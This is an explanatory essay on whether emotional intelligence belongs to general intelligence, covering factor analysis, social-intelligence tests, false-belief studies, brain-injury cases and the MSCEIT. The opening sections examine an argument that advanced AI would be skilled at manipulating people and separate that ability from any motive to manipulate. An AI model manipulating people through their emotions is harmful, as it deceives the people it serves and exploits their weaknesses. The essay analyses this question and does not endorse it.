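# Is Emotional Intelligence Part of General Intelligence, and Would It Make Advanced AI Good at Manipulation?

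## The question and the ideas it needs

Emotional intelligence is skill in perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotions, in oneself and in others. General intelligence, an older and more disputed idea, is roughly the overall mental ability that a person seems to show by doing well on quite different kinds of tests. Psychologists have asked since 1920 whether skill with people and their feelings is part of general intelligence or separate from it. To find out, they usually give the same people many tests and look at which scores rise and fall together.

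The question now matters outside psychology, because a common argument about artificial intelligence depends on the answer. It has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence includes understanding people.
3. So advanced AI will understand people.
4. So advanced AI will be good at manipulating people.

Writers on AI have made versions of this argument since 2007. It is interesting only if we assume that machines will reach general intelligence, which is a separate debate. The two claims to examine are that general intelligence includes understanding people, and that understanding people is enough to make anyone good at manipulating them. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other.

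### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

Psychologists and computer scientists typically mean different things by "general intelligence", as Gignac and Szodorai (2024) show in *Defining intelligence*. To a psychologist, it is usually *g*, the statistical factor that summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Because *g* concerns differences among people, researchers can find it only by comparing many of them. Gignac and Szodorai contrast this with the work of Hermann Ebbinghaus, who discovered basic facts about memory by experimenting on himself alone. A general factor also doesn't show how intelligent a species is. Researchers have found one in dogs and in orangutans, and no one concludes that dogs are intelligent by human standards.

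AI writers usually use "general intelligence" more broadly, to mean the whole set of mental powers that lets an agent reach its goals in many settings. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many different environments. A single machine could have that ability even if there were nothing to compare it to. Their paper describes g, but their definition doesn't depend on it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, observes that the AI debate has made little reference to research on human intelligence, where "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities and not simply to the number of abilities.

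The two senses require different support for the claim that general intelligence includes understanding people. In the broad sense, the claim is close to true by definition, because an agent that could not work out what people want would fail at a great many goals in a world full of people. If general intelligence means g, the claim is a factual one about whether people who reason well and know many words also tend to read emotions well, and how strongly. That tendency could easily be real but moderate, which would leave room for plenty of brilliant people who are hopeless with feelings. It would be a mistake to combine the certainty of the broad claim with the century of evidence on g, because the two claims are different.

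### How g comes out of test scores

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. At 1 they rise together in an exact straight-line relation, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. Some intelligence tests involve reasoning about abstract figures, while others involve memorising digits or finding synonyms (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). Yet scores on practically all of them correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50, which is a clear tendency with many exceptions.

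In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor explains the pattern. A factor is a quantity that researchers calculate from the correlations among tests rather than measure directly. A test's *loading* on a factor is the correlation between the two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on g and a mental rotation test, in which people imagine how a shape would look when turned, loads 0.6. Put all the scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Then:

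vocabulary score = 0.8 × g + a remainder

rotation score = 0.6 × g + a different remainder

Each remainder is the part of a score specific to that test, including luck. Under the model's assumptions, the remainders are unrelated to g and to each other, so the two tests share only g and their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores associated with g, which is 64% for vocabulary and 36% for rotation.

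Researchers work in the other direction, starting with the correlations and looking for loadings that would reproduce them. One correlation is not enough, because different pairs of loadings can produce the same value (0.96 × 0.5 also makes 0.48). They need at least three tests, and in practice use many more.

If a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on g and a reading test loads 0.7, the two should correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the actual correlation is 0.70, they share something beyond g, presumably skill with words. Kovacs and Conway report that, in real data, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation. Such clusters yield narrower factors beneath g, such as verbal ability.

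The same reasoning applies to emotional intelligence. If tests of emotional skill had loadings near zero on g, the skill would be separate from general intelligence. If they loaded on g and correlated with one another only as much as those loadings predict, there would be no separate emotional factor. The intermediate case is that emotional tests load on g and also share variation that g doesn't explain. Gignac and Szodorai report that g typically accounts for 35 to 50% of the variation in scores across many test batteries, which leaves room for this case.

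This arithmetic doesn't settle what g *is*. One view is that g is an ability inside each person that drives performance on every task. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a widely used IQ test, describes this as the most common interpretation and a controversial one. Kovacs and Conway reject it. They compare g to socioeconomic status, which summarizes a person's income, education and social standing but doesn't cause them. On their theory, many different tests draw on an overlapping set of processes for controlling attention. Weakness in those processes limits performance on all sorts of tasks, which produces the positive manifold without any single general ability.

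Whether g is a mechanism or a summary matters more for machines than for people. If g were a single mechanism in the brain, strengthening it should improve emotional skill along with everything else. If g only summarizes which abilities tend to occur together in people, a machine may have some of them without the others. The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), uses physical fitness as a comparison. Tests of running, lifting and jumping would all correlate across people, and factor analysis would produce a general factor of fitness, even though fitness comes from many interdependent things. Those abilities need not occur together in a machine. A motorcycle, for example, is faster than any athlete but can't do a push-up.

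*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes the related objection that applying g to AI brings in value judgements about which human abilities count as important, along with the unresolved disputes over factor analysis. Researchers can calculate a g for machines by using AI models in place of people. Krakauer did so and found that all 28 correlations among eight common AI tests were positive. But later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything, so some of that pattern may reflect progress over time. The eight tests covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics, coding and general reasoning, and none tested emotional skill.

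### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The usual model of human mental abilities has three layers, with g at the top. It combines the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn with that of John Carroll, who reanalysed 460 sets of test data and published the results in 1993. The bottom layer contains about 80 narrow abilities, such as induction (finding the rule behind a series), reading comprehension and judging spatial relations. Narrow abilities that correlate strongly with one another form the *broad abilities* of the middle layer, which psychologists also call second-stratum factors. The two best known are fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and acquired knowledge. Others cover visual processing, hearing, memory and speed.

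Gignac and Szodorai cite a 2018 review that listed 17 broad abilities, and they put the correlations between such abilities at around 0.60 to 0.65. So a new ability proposed for this middle layer should correlate well with the others and still be distinguishable from them.

Horn himself preferred to keep the model's broad abilities and drop g. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, Kyllonen reports complaints that the list of abilities has grown too long on too little evidence. Most later work still starts from this model, so the question becomes where emotional intelligence fits in it. It might be a narrow ability within acquired knowledge, a broad ability in its own right, or not part of the model at all.

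Its absence from the older lists is weak evidence for that last option. *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences* (2016), by Joel Schneider, John Mayer and Daniel Newman, separates "cool" intelligences, which deal with impersonal information such as words and shapes, from "hot" ones, which deal with emotions, personality and social relations. Twentieth-century researchers mostly studied the cool kind, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model reflects this because factor analysis can only find structure in the tests people were given.

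AI researchers have since borrowed from the same tradition, and what they count as general intelligence depends heavily on the list of abilities they start from. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its abilities. It scores systems in ten domains, each worth 10%. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, is one of five components of "on-the-spot reasoning", and recognising facial expressions comes under visual processing. Neither emotional skill nor persuasion has its own domain, so a system could score 100% without being tested on its ability to persuade people.

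Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also divide general intelligence into ten faculties, but theirs include social cognition, under which they list theory of mind, negotiation, deception and persuasion. By that standard, a system that could not persuade would fall short of general intelligence, so much of the conclusion about manipulation is already contained in the definition. Burnell and colleagues name social cognition among the areas where good tests for AI are scarce. Kyllonen uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model as a base for assessing machines and proposes adding emotional intelligence and a joint category of collaboration and communication.

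### Understanding, influence and motive

Knowing what someone feels, being able to change what they feel or do, and wanting to change it are three different things. Ordinary talk about "people skills" treats them as one, partly because the people who come to mind, such as a gifted teacher or a con artist, have all three.

A person can understand other people's emotions without being able to influence them, and can be able to influence them without wanting to. A shy guest may sense what everyone at a dinner party is feeling but be unable to change the mood. A teenager who nags for a new phone until the parents give in has influenced them with very little insight into their feelings. A doctor may see exactly how to frighten a patient into agreeing to an operation, and be able to do it, but not want to.

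Burnell and colleagues' list for machines separates theory of mind from persuasion and deception, which it places under social skills. They say evaluators must also study a system's *propensities*, or what it tends to do, separately from what it can do. The same gap between ability and tendency exists in people. Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's *maximal* capacity, and they note that overall intelligence correlates only about 0.45 with how much people habitually engage in intellectual activity.

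The four-step argument concludes only that an AI would be good at manipulating people. Concluding that it would manipulate them requires a further premise about motive. The motive could come from a political campaign or a fraudster instructing the system, and then only the system's skill limits the harm. Ability therefore matters even if one is confident that AI systems will not want to manipulate anyone. But evidence that a system understands emotion is not evidence that it can influence people, and evidence of either ability does not directly show what the system is inclined to do.

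### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion in the broad sense is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is harder to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, reports no agreed definition. It starts with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, she plans to do another, and his reasons have not persuaded her. He might make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, nag her, threaten to withdraw his friendship, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call any of these manipulative, and nearly all work through feelings.

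Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what such tactics have in common. One defines manipulation as hidden influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, but the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what is going on. Another defines it as trickery that leads people into false beliefs or misplaced emotions. This account fits lies but has trouble with emotional blackmail, since the blackmailer's threat may be sincere. A third defines it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers emotional blackmail but leaves out quiet misdirection. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow combined these ideas, defining manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain what the two halves have in common. The definition still works well enough for sorting cases, and a serviceable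 version is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can weigh.

An appeal to emotion is not manipulation on that definition merely because it is emotional. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs are meant to disturb, and the danger they show is real. Asking a bully to imagine being bullied appeals to feeling as much as to fact. Emotional skill can therefore serve honest persuasion as well as manipulation. Patients may be more willing to accept an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately chooses the encouraging version is manipulating them.

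People who write about AI also use "persuasion" in different senses. The communication researcher Felix Simon, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), reserves the word for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which deceives. In the wide sense, a successful lie is both persuasion and manipulation. In the experiments Simon describes, researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot and then measure how far their opinions have moved, often on a scale from 0 to 100, with the average shift given in percentage points. Sound reasons and invented ones can produce the same ten-point shift, so researchers also have to read the conversations to tell persuasion from manipulation.

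## 1904 to 1990: Early tests of social intelligence, and people in whom it parts from IQ

### Spearman's schoolchildren

The research on g began in a village school in Berkshire, where Charles Spearman tested the 24 oldest children on how finely they could tell apart musical pitches, shades of light and small weights. There were no IQ tests yet, so he used other people's opinions to measure the children's intelligence. The schoolmaster ranked the pupils for brightness. The oldest girl ranked her companions for "sharpness and common sense out of school", and the second oldest child then did the same, without knowing the question in advance.

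That ranking by playmates is the study's closest measure of social skill, and Spearman put its correlation with general intelligence at 0.98. The figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. It depends on the opinions of two children, who may well have credited their clever friends with common sense. Spearman also corrected for measurement errors, which make a correlation look smaller than it is, by dividing the observed value by a number that reflects how well repeated measurements agree. This correction is unstable in small samples. In the village, it raised an observed average correlation of 0.38 between the sensory tests and the intelligence rankings to 1.01, which is higher than a correlation can be.

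Spearman had better data from an exclusive preparatory school, where he compared boys' results in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and sense of pitch. All 15 correlations were positive. Classics correlated 0.78 with English, 0.70 with mathematics, 0.66 with pitch and 0.63 with music. French correlated 0.67, 0.67, 0.65 and 0.57 with the same four measures. The classics correlations were therefore between 1.02 and 1.16 times the French ones, which is roughly what a single general factor would produce. If each correlation is the product of two measures' loadings on that factor, the ratio of the classics correlation to the French one should be the same for every measure.

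Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He was sensible to allow for more than one function, because the correlations turned out to have other possible explanations.

### Four accounts of g

The oldest rival explanation came from a dice game in Thomson's (1916) *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*. He and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys. Each boy's score on each of ten "tests" was the sum of certain dice. By design, there was no general factor, because 109 of the dice counted towards only one test and the other 36 counted towards several but never more than five.

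The tests still correlated, because they shared dice. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5 ÷ √(20 × 21) = 0.24. Thomson then applied Spearman's check, which should come out near 1 if a general factor is present. The average result was 1.04. Thomson claimed that the mathematics could not distinguish one factor common to every test from many smaller factors that overlap, not that general ability was a fiction.

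Thomson later developed this into a theory in which the mind contains many small elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random share of them. Suppose a vocabulary test draws on 64% of the bonds and a mental rotation test on 36%. Their expected correlation is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on a single factor would give the same value, so no set of test scores can be used to tell the two theories apart on this point. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, uses this equivalence against Thomson. He argues that if any bond can help with any task, each bond is already a bit of general ability, and Thomson has only divided g into pieces. This seems right about the later theory, but it doesn't apply to the original dice, because each of them counted towards a fixed and limited set of tests.

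A more recent theory, called mutualism, explains the correlations by how abilities develop. In the version that van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe, a child's abilities help one another to grow, much as species in an ecosystem can. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. The model is roughly:

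growth of an ability = its own growth, which slows near a limit + a boost from each of the other abilities

Weak links between a few of the abilities are enough to make all the adult scores correlate positively, even if the limits are completely unrelated to one another, so that no single thing makes a child good at everything. In the simplest case, mutualism and a one-factor model imply exactly the same pattern of scores.

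Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory holds that many tests draw on shared processes for controlling attention. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains how the theory treats compensation. Under the theory, a person can make up for a weak process within one domain, such as language, by using other processes from that domain, but can't make up for a weak general process, however strong their other abilities are.

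These theories differ on whether raising g would raise social skill. If Spearman was right and g is a cause, raising it should raise every ability that depends on it, in proportion to the loading. With a loading of 0.6, a person whose g rose by one standard deviation would gain 0.6 of a standard deviation in social skill. On Thomson's theory, g is not a single thing that could be raised. Someone could improve many of the elements that intelligence tests draw on and gain no social skill, if social tasks drew on other elements. Under mutualism, social skill would improve only if it was linked to the abilities that had improved, and the gain would take time. Van der Maas and colleagues note that improvement in one ability often spreads only weakly, and only to related ones. If process overlap theory is correct, better attention would help a person who was too distracted to follow a conversation,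 but not one who already follows it well and can't read faces.

Psychologists have not settled which of the four accounts is right. The usual objection to g as a cause is that, after a century, researchers still don't agree on what it is in the brain. All four accounts predict positive correlations, so we could not tell from a correlation between social skill and IQ whether improving one would improve the other.

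### Thorndike's third intelligence

The idea of a separate social intelligence comes from *Intelligence and Its Uses*, a *Harper's* magazine article by the educational psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920). He proposed that for practical purposes people have three intelligences. Abstract intelligence deals with ideas and symbols, and mechanical intelligence deals with things like engines and guns. Social intelligence is the ability to "understand and manage" other people, whatever their age or sex, and to deal with them sensibly. This definition treats understanding people and influencing them as one ability.

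Thorndike accepted that someone good in one respect is usually above average in others, but he called the correlation "far from perfect". He wrote that people are fairly consistent within each intelligence and vary much more between one intelligence and another. He thought a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk, a confidence man or, given a few other traits, a parish priest, while the best mechanic in a factory might fail as its foreman. Later researchers could test this claim, because if he was right, tests of social intelligence should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of anything else.

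Thorndike gave examples but no data, and he doubted that a good test was possible. A tester might show a child photographs of women and ask which one is worried, or which one the child would ask for help. But he suspected that pictures could not replace real people, because social intelligence needs someone to respond to and time to adapt, and it works through face, voice and gesture. He thought people showed plenty of it in nurseries, barracks and salesrooms, but that laboratory tests would fail to capture it.

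Fred Moss, a psychologist at George Washington University, tried to test it with pencil and paper anyway. In October 1925 the university's 1,200 students took an examination that he had designed to identify "good mixers" who would get along in the world, according to The Harvard Crimson (1925). Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, list the parts of a later short form of this George Washington Social Intelligence Test. People had to:

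- find a solution to a social problem
- pick out faces they had studied earlier
- mark statements about human behaviour true or false
- name the state of mind behind a remark
- choose the best ending for a joke

Most of the test involves reading. Moss's colleague Thelma Hunt reported in 1928 that total scores correlated 0.54 with an early intelligence test, and Weis and Süß cite correlations of up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence. A correlation of 0.70 means that the two sets of scores share about half their variation. This overlap might be acceptable if the test also correlated with other measures of social intelligence, but Weis and Süß found no evidence that it did.

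Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, and Saul Stein reviewed the attempts to measure social intelligence in 1937. They judged that Moss's test depended so much on handling words and ideas that differences in abstract intelligence hid any differences in social intelligence. A social ability might still exist that the test had failed to measure, just as a written exam on swimming would mostly measure how well people read.

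Newer tests have the same problem. In *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* (2021), Navarro, Goring and Conway analysed the scores of 278 American students on two tests of theory of mind. In one, students chose the word that best described the expression in a photograph of a pair of eyes. In the other, they read stories in which somebody might commit a social blunder, and worked out what the characters thought and felt. The researchers estimated g from college admission tests in mathematics, English and reading. Students one standard deviation higher on g were, on average, about 0.57 standard deviations higher on the theory-of-mind factor.

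An earlier analysis of part of the same data had concluded that theory of mind was not much more than g. Navarro and colleagues then treated g as an index made up of the three admission tests, without assuming that it caused anything. In this model the mathematics test contributed almost nothing, and removing it left the result unchanged. They concluded that the relationship between g and theory of mind came largely from shared language ability. But mathematics scores also correlated with theory of mind (0.20 with the eyes test, against 0.30 for English), so more general abilities may also play a part.

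### Is it just intelligence applied to people?

David Wechsler, who created the most widely used IQ tests for adults, explained such correlations more simply. He wrote in 1958 that social intelligence is just general intelligence applied to social situations. In one of his subtests, people arranged pictures to tell a story. This often required them to understand a social scene, but he saw no need for a separate ability to explain who did well.

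His view is hard to refute as it stands, because "applied" is so broad. Two equally intelligent people may differ in social skill because one is more interested in people or has spent more time with them. A stricter version can be tested. If g is all that social tests have in common, they should not correlate with one another more than their g loadings imply.

By 1960 most leading researchers on mental testing had dismissed social intelligence, according to the Association for Psychological Science column *History, Her Story*. The column describes the previous four decades as a largely mindless search for anything that correlated with Moss's "ill-conceived" test. J. P. Guilford was the main exception. His model of the intellect contained 120 abilities, one for each combination of five mental operations, four kinds of content they worked on and six kinds of product that resulted. One kind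 of content was other people's behaviour, so 30 of the abilities (5 × 6) were social.

Guilford and his colleagues wrote tests for some of the 30 abilities, using mostly pictures to avoid the trouble with Moss's test. In one, people saw three facial expressions and chose a fourth that belonged with them. In another, called Cartoon Predictions, they chose the drawing that best completed a story. Guilford's group reported that scores had no substantial correlations with general intellectual ability, which looked like the separation Edward Thorndike had expected.

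Later studies disagreed about whether social intelligence is independent of IQ. Weis and Süß report that a large 1982 study supported an independent ability but found no common factor across different methods of testing it. In 1991 another team found that four of Guilford's tests loaded on the same factor as a vocabulary test. The tests evidently still had something in common with IQ tests, even with the words removed from their questions. Weis and Süß suspect this was due to the format, because a tightly structured puzzle with unfamiliar material resembles an intelligence test whatever its subject.

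Social intelligence was often easier to separate from academic intelligence when researchers watched people behave. In a 1983 study, observers rated how people handled an interview, including whether they spoke effectively and responded appropriately. These ratings correlated more with other measures of social skill than with academic intelligence, and the social measures formed their own factor. A year later, another team asked people to play a doctor interviewing a patient. Their performance had few substantial correlations with academic intelligence, and some of those were negative.

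A low correlation with IQ doesn't by itself show that a test measures a separate social ability, because a test that measures nothing reliably will also have a low correlation with IQ. The social measures also need to correlate with each other. In a 1990 study with videotaped scenes, those correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.37. The 1983 study is the best support for Edward Thorndike because its social measures correlated with each other and had a low correlation with IQ.

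Howard Gardner's 1983 book *Frames of Mind* proposed seven intelligences, including interpersonal intelligence, the ability to notice other people's moods, motives and intentions. Gardner argued that psychologists were looking for the wrong kind of evidence. He gave factor analysis little weight and relied more on brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare the rest, and on people with a single extraordinary talent.

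Researchers who work with tests replied that abilities can look independent in striking cases and still correlate in everyone else. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences Gardner had by then proposed. The interpersonal tests loaded substantially on g, as did the verbal, spatial and mathematical ones. This counts against interpersonal intelligence being unrelated to g, but it doesn't explain the striking cases Gardner relied on. Two of the best-known cases of this kind were reported in 1985.

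### Where will Sally look for her marble?

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used two dolls, Sally and Anne, to test whether children could understand a mistaken belief. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved. A child who points to the box is answering from their own knowledge of where the marble is.

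The experimenter tested three groups of children:

| Group | Number | Average age | Average IQ | Passed both trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 82 | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 64 | 12 (86%) |
| Typical preschool | 27 | 4 years 5 months | not tested | 23 (85%) |

The autistic children did far worse at understanding beliefs than the children with Down's syndrome, even though they had higher IQs and a higher average verbal mental age on a vocabulary test (5 years 5 months against 2 years 11 months). If understanding beliefs were only general intelligence applied to people, the autistic children should have done better.

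Baron-Cohen and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations. Every child could say where the marble really was and where it had been at the start, so none had lost track of the story. In the second trial, the marble went into the experimenter's pocket. The 16 autistic children who failed pointed to the pocket, so they were not guessing or just pointing to the box again. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children have a specific difficulty representing other people's beliefs, largely independent of general intellectual level.

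The difficulty of the reasoning doesn't by itself explain why autistic children have trouble with false beliefs. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs a ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where it will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, but the child doesn't have to think about a mind. In experiments over the next few years, autistic children generally did well with photographs and still had trouble with beliefs.

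Language is a more serious complication. Francesca Happé reported in 1995 that typical children had an even chance of passing false-belief tests at a verbal mental age of about four, while autistic children reached that point at about nine. The gap supports the idea that autistic children have a specific difficulty with understanding other people's beliefs. But autistic children with better language were also more likely to pass, perhaps because they could reason their way to an answer that other children reach without effort. General ability may therefore compensate for weak social ability, at least on a simple test acted out with dolls in a quiet room.

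Compensation of that kind would make passing a test poor evidence of everyday skill. The four autistic children who passed in 1985 still had social difficulties, since the diagnosis requires them. According to The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism*, autistic children also did worse on a harder test from 1989 that involves one person's beliefs about another's beliefs. In *Linearly integrating speed and accuracy to measure individual differences*, Livingston, Shah and Happé (2023) describe the evidence linking theory of mind to social behaviour as mixed, both in autism and in the general population. They partly blame the tests, many of which produce too little variation in scores and fail to account for general mental ability.

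In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, challenged the idea that the difficulty lies only in autistic people. He argued that non-autistic people often misread autistic people too, so a failed conversation between them is a failure on both sides. He called this the double empathy problem. It doesn't explain why a child would expect Sally to look in the box, because Sally is a doll with one simple belief and no unusual way of expressing it. But it gives us less reason to conclude from that mistake that autistic people generally can't understand others. Skill with people may depend a good deal on who those people are, and a single score for social intelligence would hide that.

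### The accountant who could not run his life

Patient EVR was a successful accountant of 35 when doctors found a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. The operation to remove it damaged the orbital and lower inner parts of the lobes, roughly the area above the eyes. He went back to work after three months. Loring and Meador (2006) recount in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* that he put his savings into a business with a former colleague whom their employer had fired, and lost everything. Several employers then fired EVR, usually for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce.

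Eslinger and Damasio published the case in 1985. EVR's measured intelligence was superior, and other neurological and psychological examinations found nothing wrong. People took him for a malingerer because he coped badly despite his test results. His altered behaviour had persisted unchanged for eight years. Eslinger and Damasio did not see the same changes in comparison patients with damage to other parts of the frontal lobes, which suggests that the location of the injury mattered.

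EVR kept more social intelligence than people often suggest when they describe his case as one of high IQ without it. Loring and Meador note that his manners and temper remained appropriate. Much of what went wrong involved money, punctuality and planning. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested his social knowledge directly, using tasks that included Guilford's Cartoon Predictions, and he did as well as healthy people. He could work out what others were likely to do and what would follow from his own actions, but somehow that knowledge did not guide his decisions.

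EVR's case is good evidence that a person can understand social situations and still manage them badly. But since his understanding of people and his intelligence both seem to have survived, it is poor evidence that the two are separate. His intelligence may also have been less intact than his IQ suggested. In 1995 John Duncan and colleagues described patients with frontal injuries who scored high on Wechsler's tests but did much worse on puzzles with unfamiliar figures. Wechsler's tests draw partly on knowledge that people acquired before their injury, which can survive even when fluid reasoning does not.

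Single cases also need care because injuries to the same region can have very different effects. Loring and Meador describe K.M., a 27-year-old man who had become violent and stubborn after a head injury and severe epilepsy. Surgeons removed about a third of his frontal lobes. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, possibly because he took a different form of the test, and his personality improved so much that he became one of the more popular people in his village. The removed tissue was already damaged and causing seizures, so losing it may have helped the rest of his brain work.

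### How both kinds of evidence can be true

A correlation describes a tendency across many people, so it allows for exceptions. Spearman made this point in 1904 about the best musician at the preparatory school, who was "far from standing high intellectually" even though music and intelligence correlated. He wrote that a correlation lets us calculate how many such boys to expect.

Suppose that social skill and g correlate 0.5 and that both follow the usual bell curve. People with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would then have an expected social skill 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above average. But they would vary widely, and about one in eight would be below average socially. Some brilliant people can therefore have poor social skills even if the correlation is fairly strong, and explaining this doesn't require a brain injury or diagnosis.

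The difference in the children in the 1985 experiment was too large and consistent to be ordinary scatter, which suggests that understanding beliefs depends partly on mechanisms that general reasoning doesn't need. The two abilities can still be correlated in the population. People with long left legs nearly always have long right legs, since the same genes and childhood diet affect both, yet an accident can shorten just one leg. Abilities may likewise develop together while depending on different parts of the brain. As van der Maas and colleagues point out, a general factor in people's scores does not imply a single module for general intelligence in the brain.

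Unusual cases can also be too rare to affect a correlation much. Baron-Cohen and colleagues put the rate of autism, as doctors then diagnosed it, at about 4 in 10,000 children. A random sample of 1,000 people would probably have included at most one autistic person, whose scores would barely have changed the correlation between social skill and IQ.

The false-belief results count against the strict form of Wechsler's view, in which social understanding is just general intelligence. They don't refute g, because Spearman's model always allowed performance on each test to depend partly on an ability specific to that test. They also don't show how closely social skill and intelligence are related in most people. Measuring that requires giving a good test of skill with people or their feelings to a large sample of ordinary people, and psychologists had no such test in 1985.

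## 1990 to 2010: Emotional intelligence becomes a test with right answers

### The four branches

In 1990 two American psychologists, Peter Salovey and John Mayer, proposed a narrower concept than social intelligence. Their paper *Emotional intelligence* defined emotional intelligence as the ability to keep track of one's own and other people's feelings, tell those feelings apart, and use the information to guide thought and action. According to Ashkanasy and Daus, in *Rumors of the Death of Emotional Intelligence in Organizational Behavior*, Wayne Payne had already used the phrase in a doctoral dissertation but never published his theory.

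The definition assumes that emotions carry information. Fear signals a threat and sadness signals a loss, so people can read them correctly or incorrectly, and a psychologist can in principle write a test with right answers. Mayer and Salovey (1993), in *The intelligence of emotional intelligence*, contrasted extraversion, which is a preference, with knowing what someone else feels, which is an ability. They left open whether that ability comes from g or is partly independent of it.

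Their first model was broad enough to include creative thinking and flexible planning. In 1997 they replaced it with four abilities, or branches: perceiving emotions, using emotions to help thinking, understanding emotions, and managing them. *Emotional intelligence: New ability or eclectic traits?* (Mayer, Salovey and Caruso, 2008) illustrates the branches with a young man visiting a friend who is unconscious after a car accident. He sees worry in the relatives' faces and notices his guilty relief at having been spared (perceiving). Their anxiety turns his attention from his own concerns to his friend's well-being, and the energy from his fear and relief moves him to talk with the family (using). He recognises that the family is in shock and thinks about how their feelings are likely to change (understanding). Then he steadies himself, asks the parents how they are holding up, and listens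 (managing).

In 2002 Mayer, Salovey and their colleague David Caruso published a test of the four branches, with 141 questions and two tasks for each branch. Brackett and Salovey (2006), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT)*, describe the tasks. One from each branch gives the flavour:

- Perceiving: people look at a photograph of a face and rate, from 1 to 5, how much of each of five emotions it expresses.
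- Using: people imagine feeling an emotion such as shame and rate how closely it resembles words like "cold", "blue" and "sweet".
- Understanding: people choose which feeling is likeliest to become anger if it grows stronger and seems unjust. The options are frustration, guilt, melancholy and fatigue, and the best answer is frustration.
- Managing: people read a short story and rate how well various actions would deal with the emotions in it.

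Nobody who takes the test has to calm anyone down. On the managing tasks, they only have to say what would work.

### Goleman and the questionnaires

Most people heard of emotional intelligence from Daniel Goleman, a *New York Times* journalist. He was researching a book on emotional literacy in schools when he came across Salovey and Mayer's work, and he named the book *Emotional Intelligence*. It came out in 1995 and became a bestseller. Goleman started from their early model but added persistence, zeal, self-control and good character in general. He wrote that emotional intelligence could be as powerful as IQ, and sometimes more so. A few years later he wrote that it accounted for "nearly 90% of the difference" between star performers at work and average ones.

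Mayer, Salovey and Caruso call such claims misleading and unsupported. If Goleman's 90% is a share of the variation in performance, emotional intelligence would have to correlate about 0.95 with performance, since 0.95 squared is about 0.90. They cite a standard by which a correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 is good for predicting complex behaviour, and a correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation. In 2005 Goleman wrote that people who believed in effects that large had misunderstood his 1995 book.

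The broader idea suited questionnaires, on which people rate themselves on statements such as "I understand my emotions well". Reuven Bar-On had developed one for a dissertation on psychological well-being. After reading Goleman's book, he relabelled it the EQ-i, a measure of emotional intelligence. Other researchers kept using questionnaires but were clearer about what the questionnaires measure. In *Measuring Trait Emotional Intelligence*, Pérez, Petrides and Furnham (2005) distinguish *trait* emotional intelligence, which is roughly people's confidence in their own emotional skill, from *ability* emotional intelligence, which has to be measured with a performance test.

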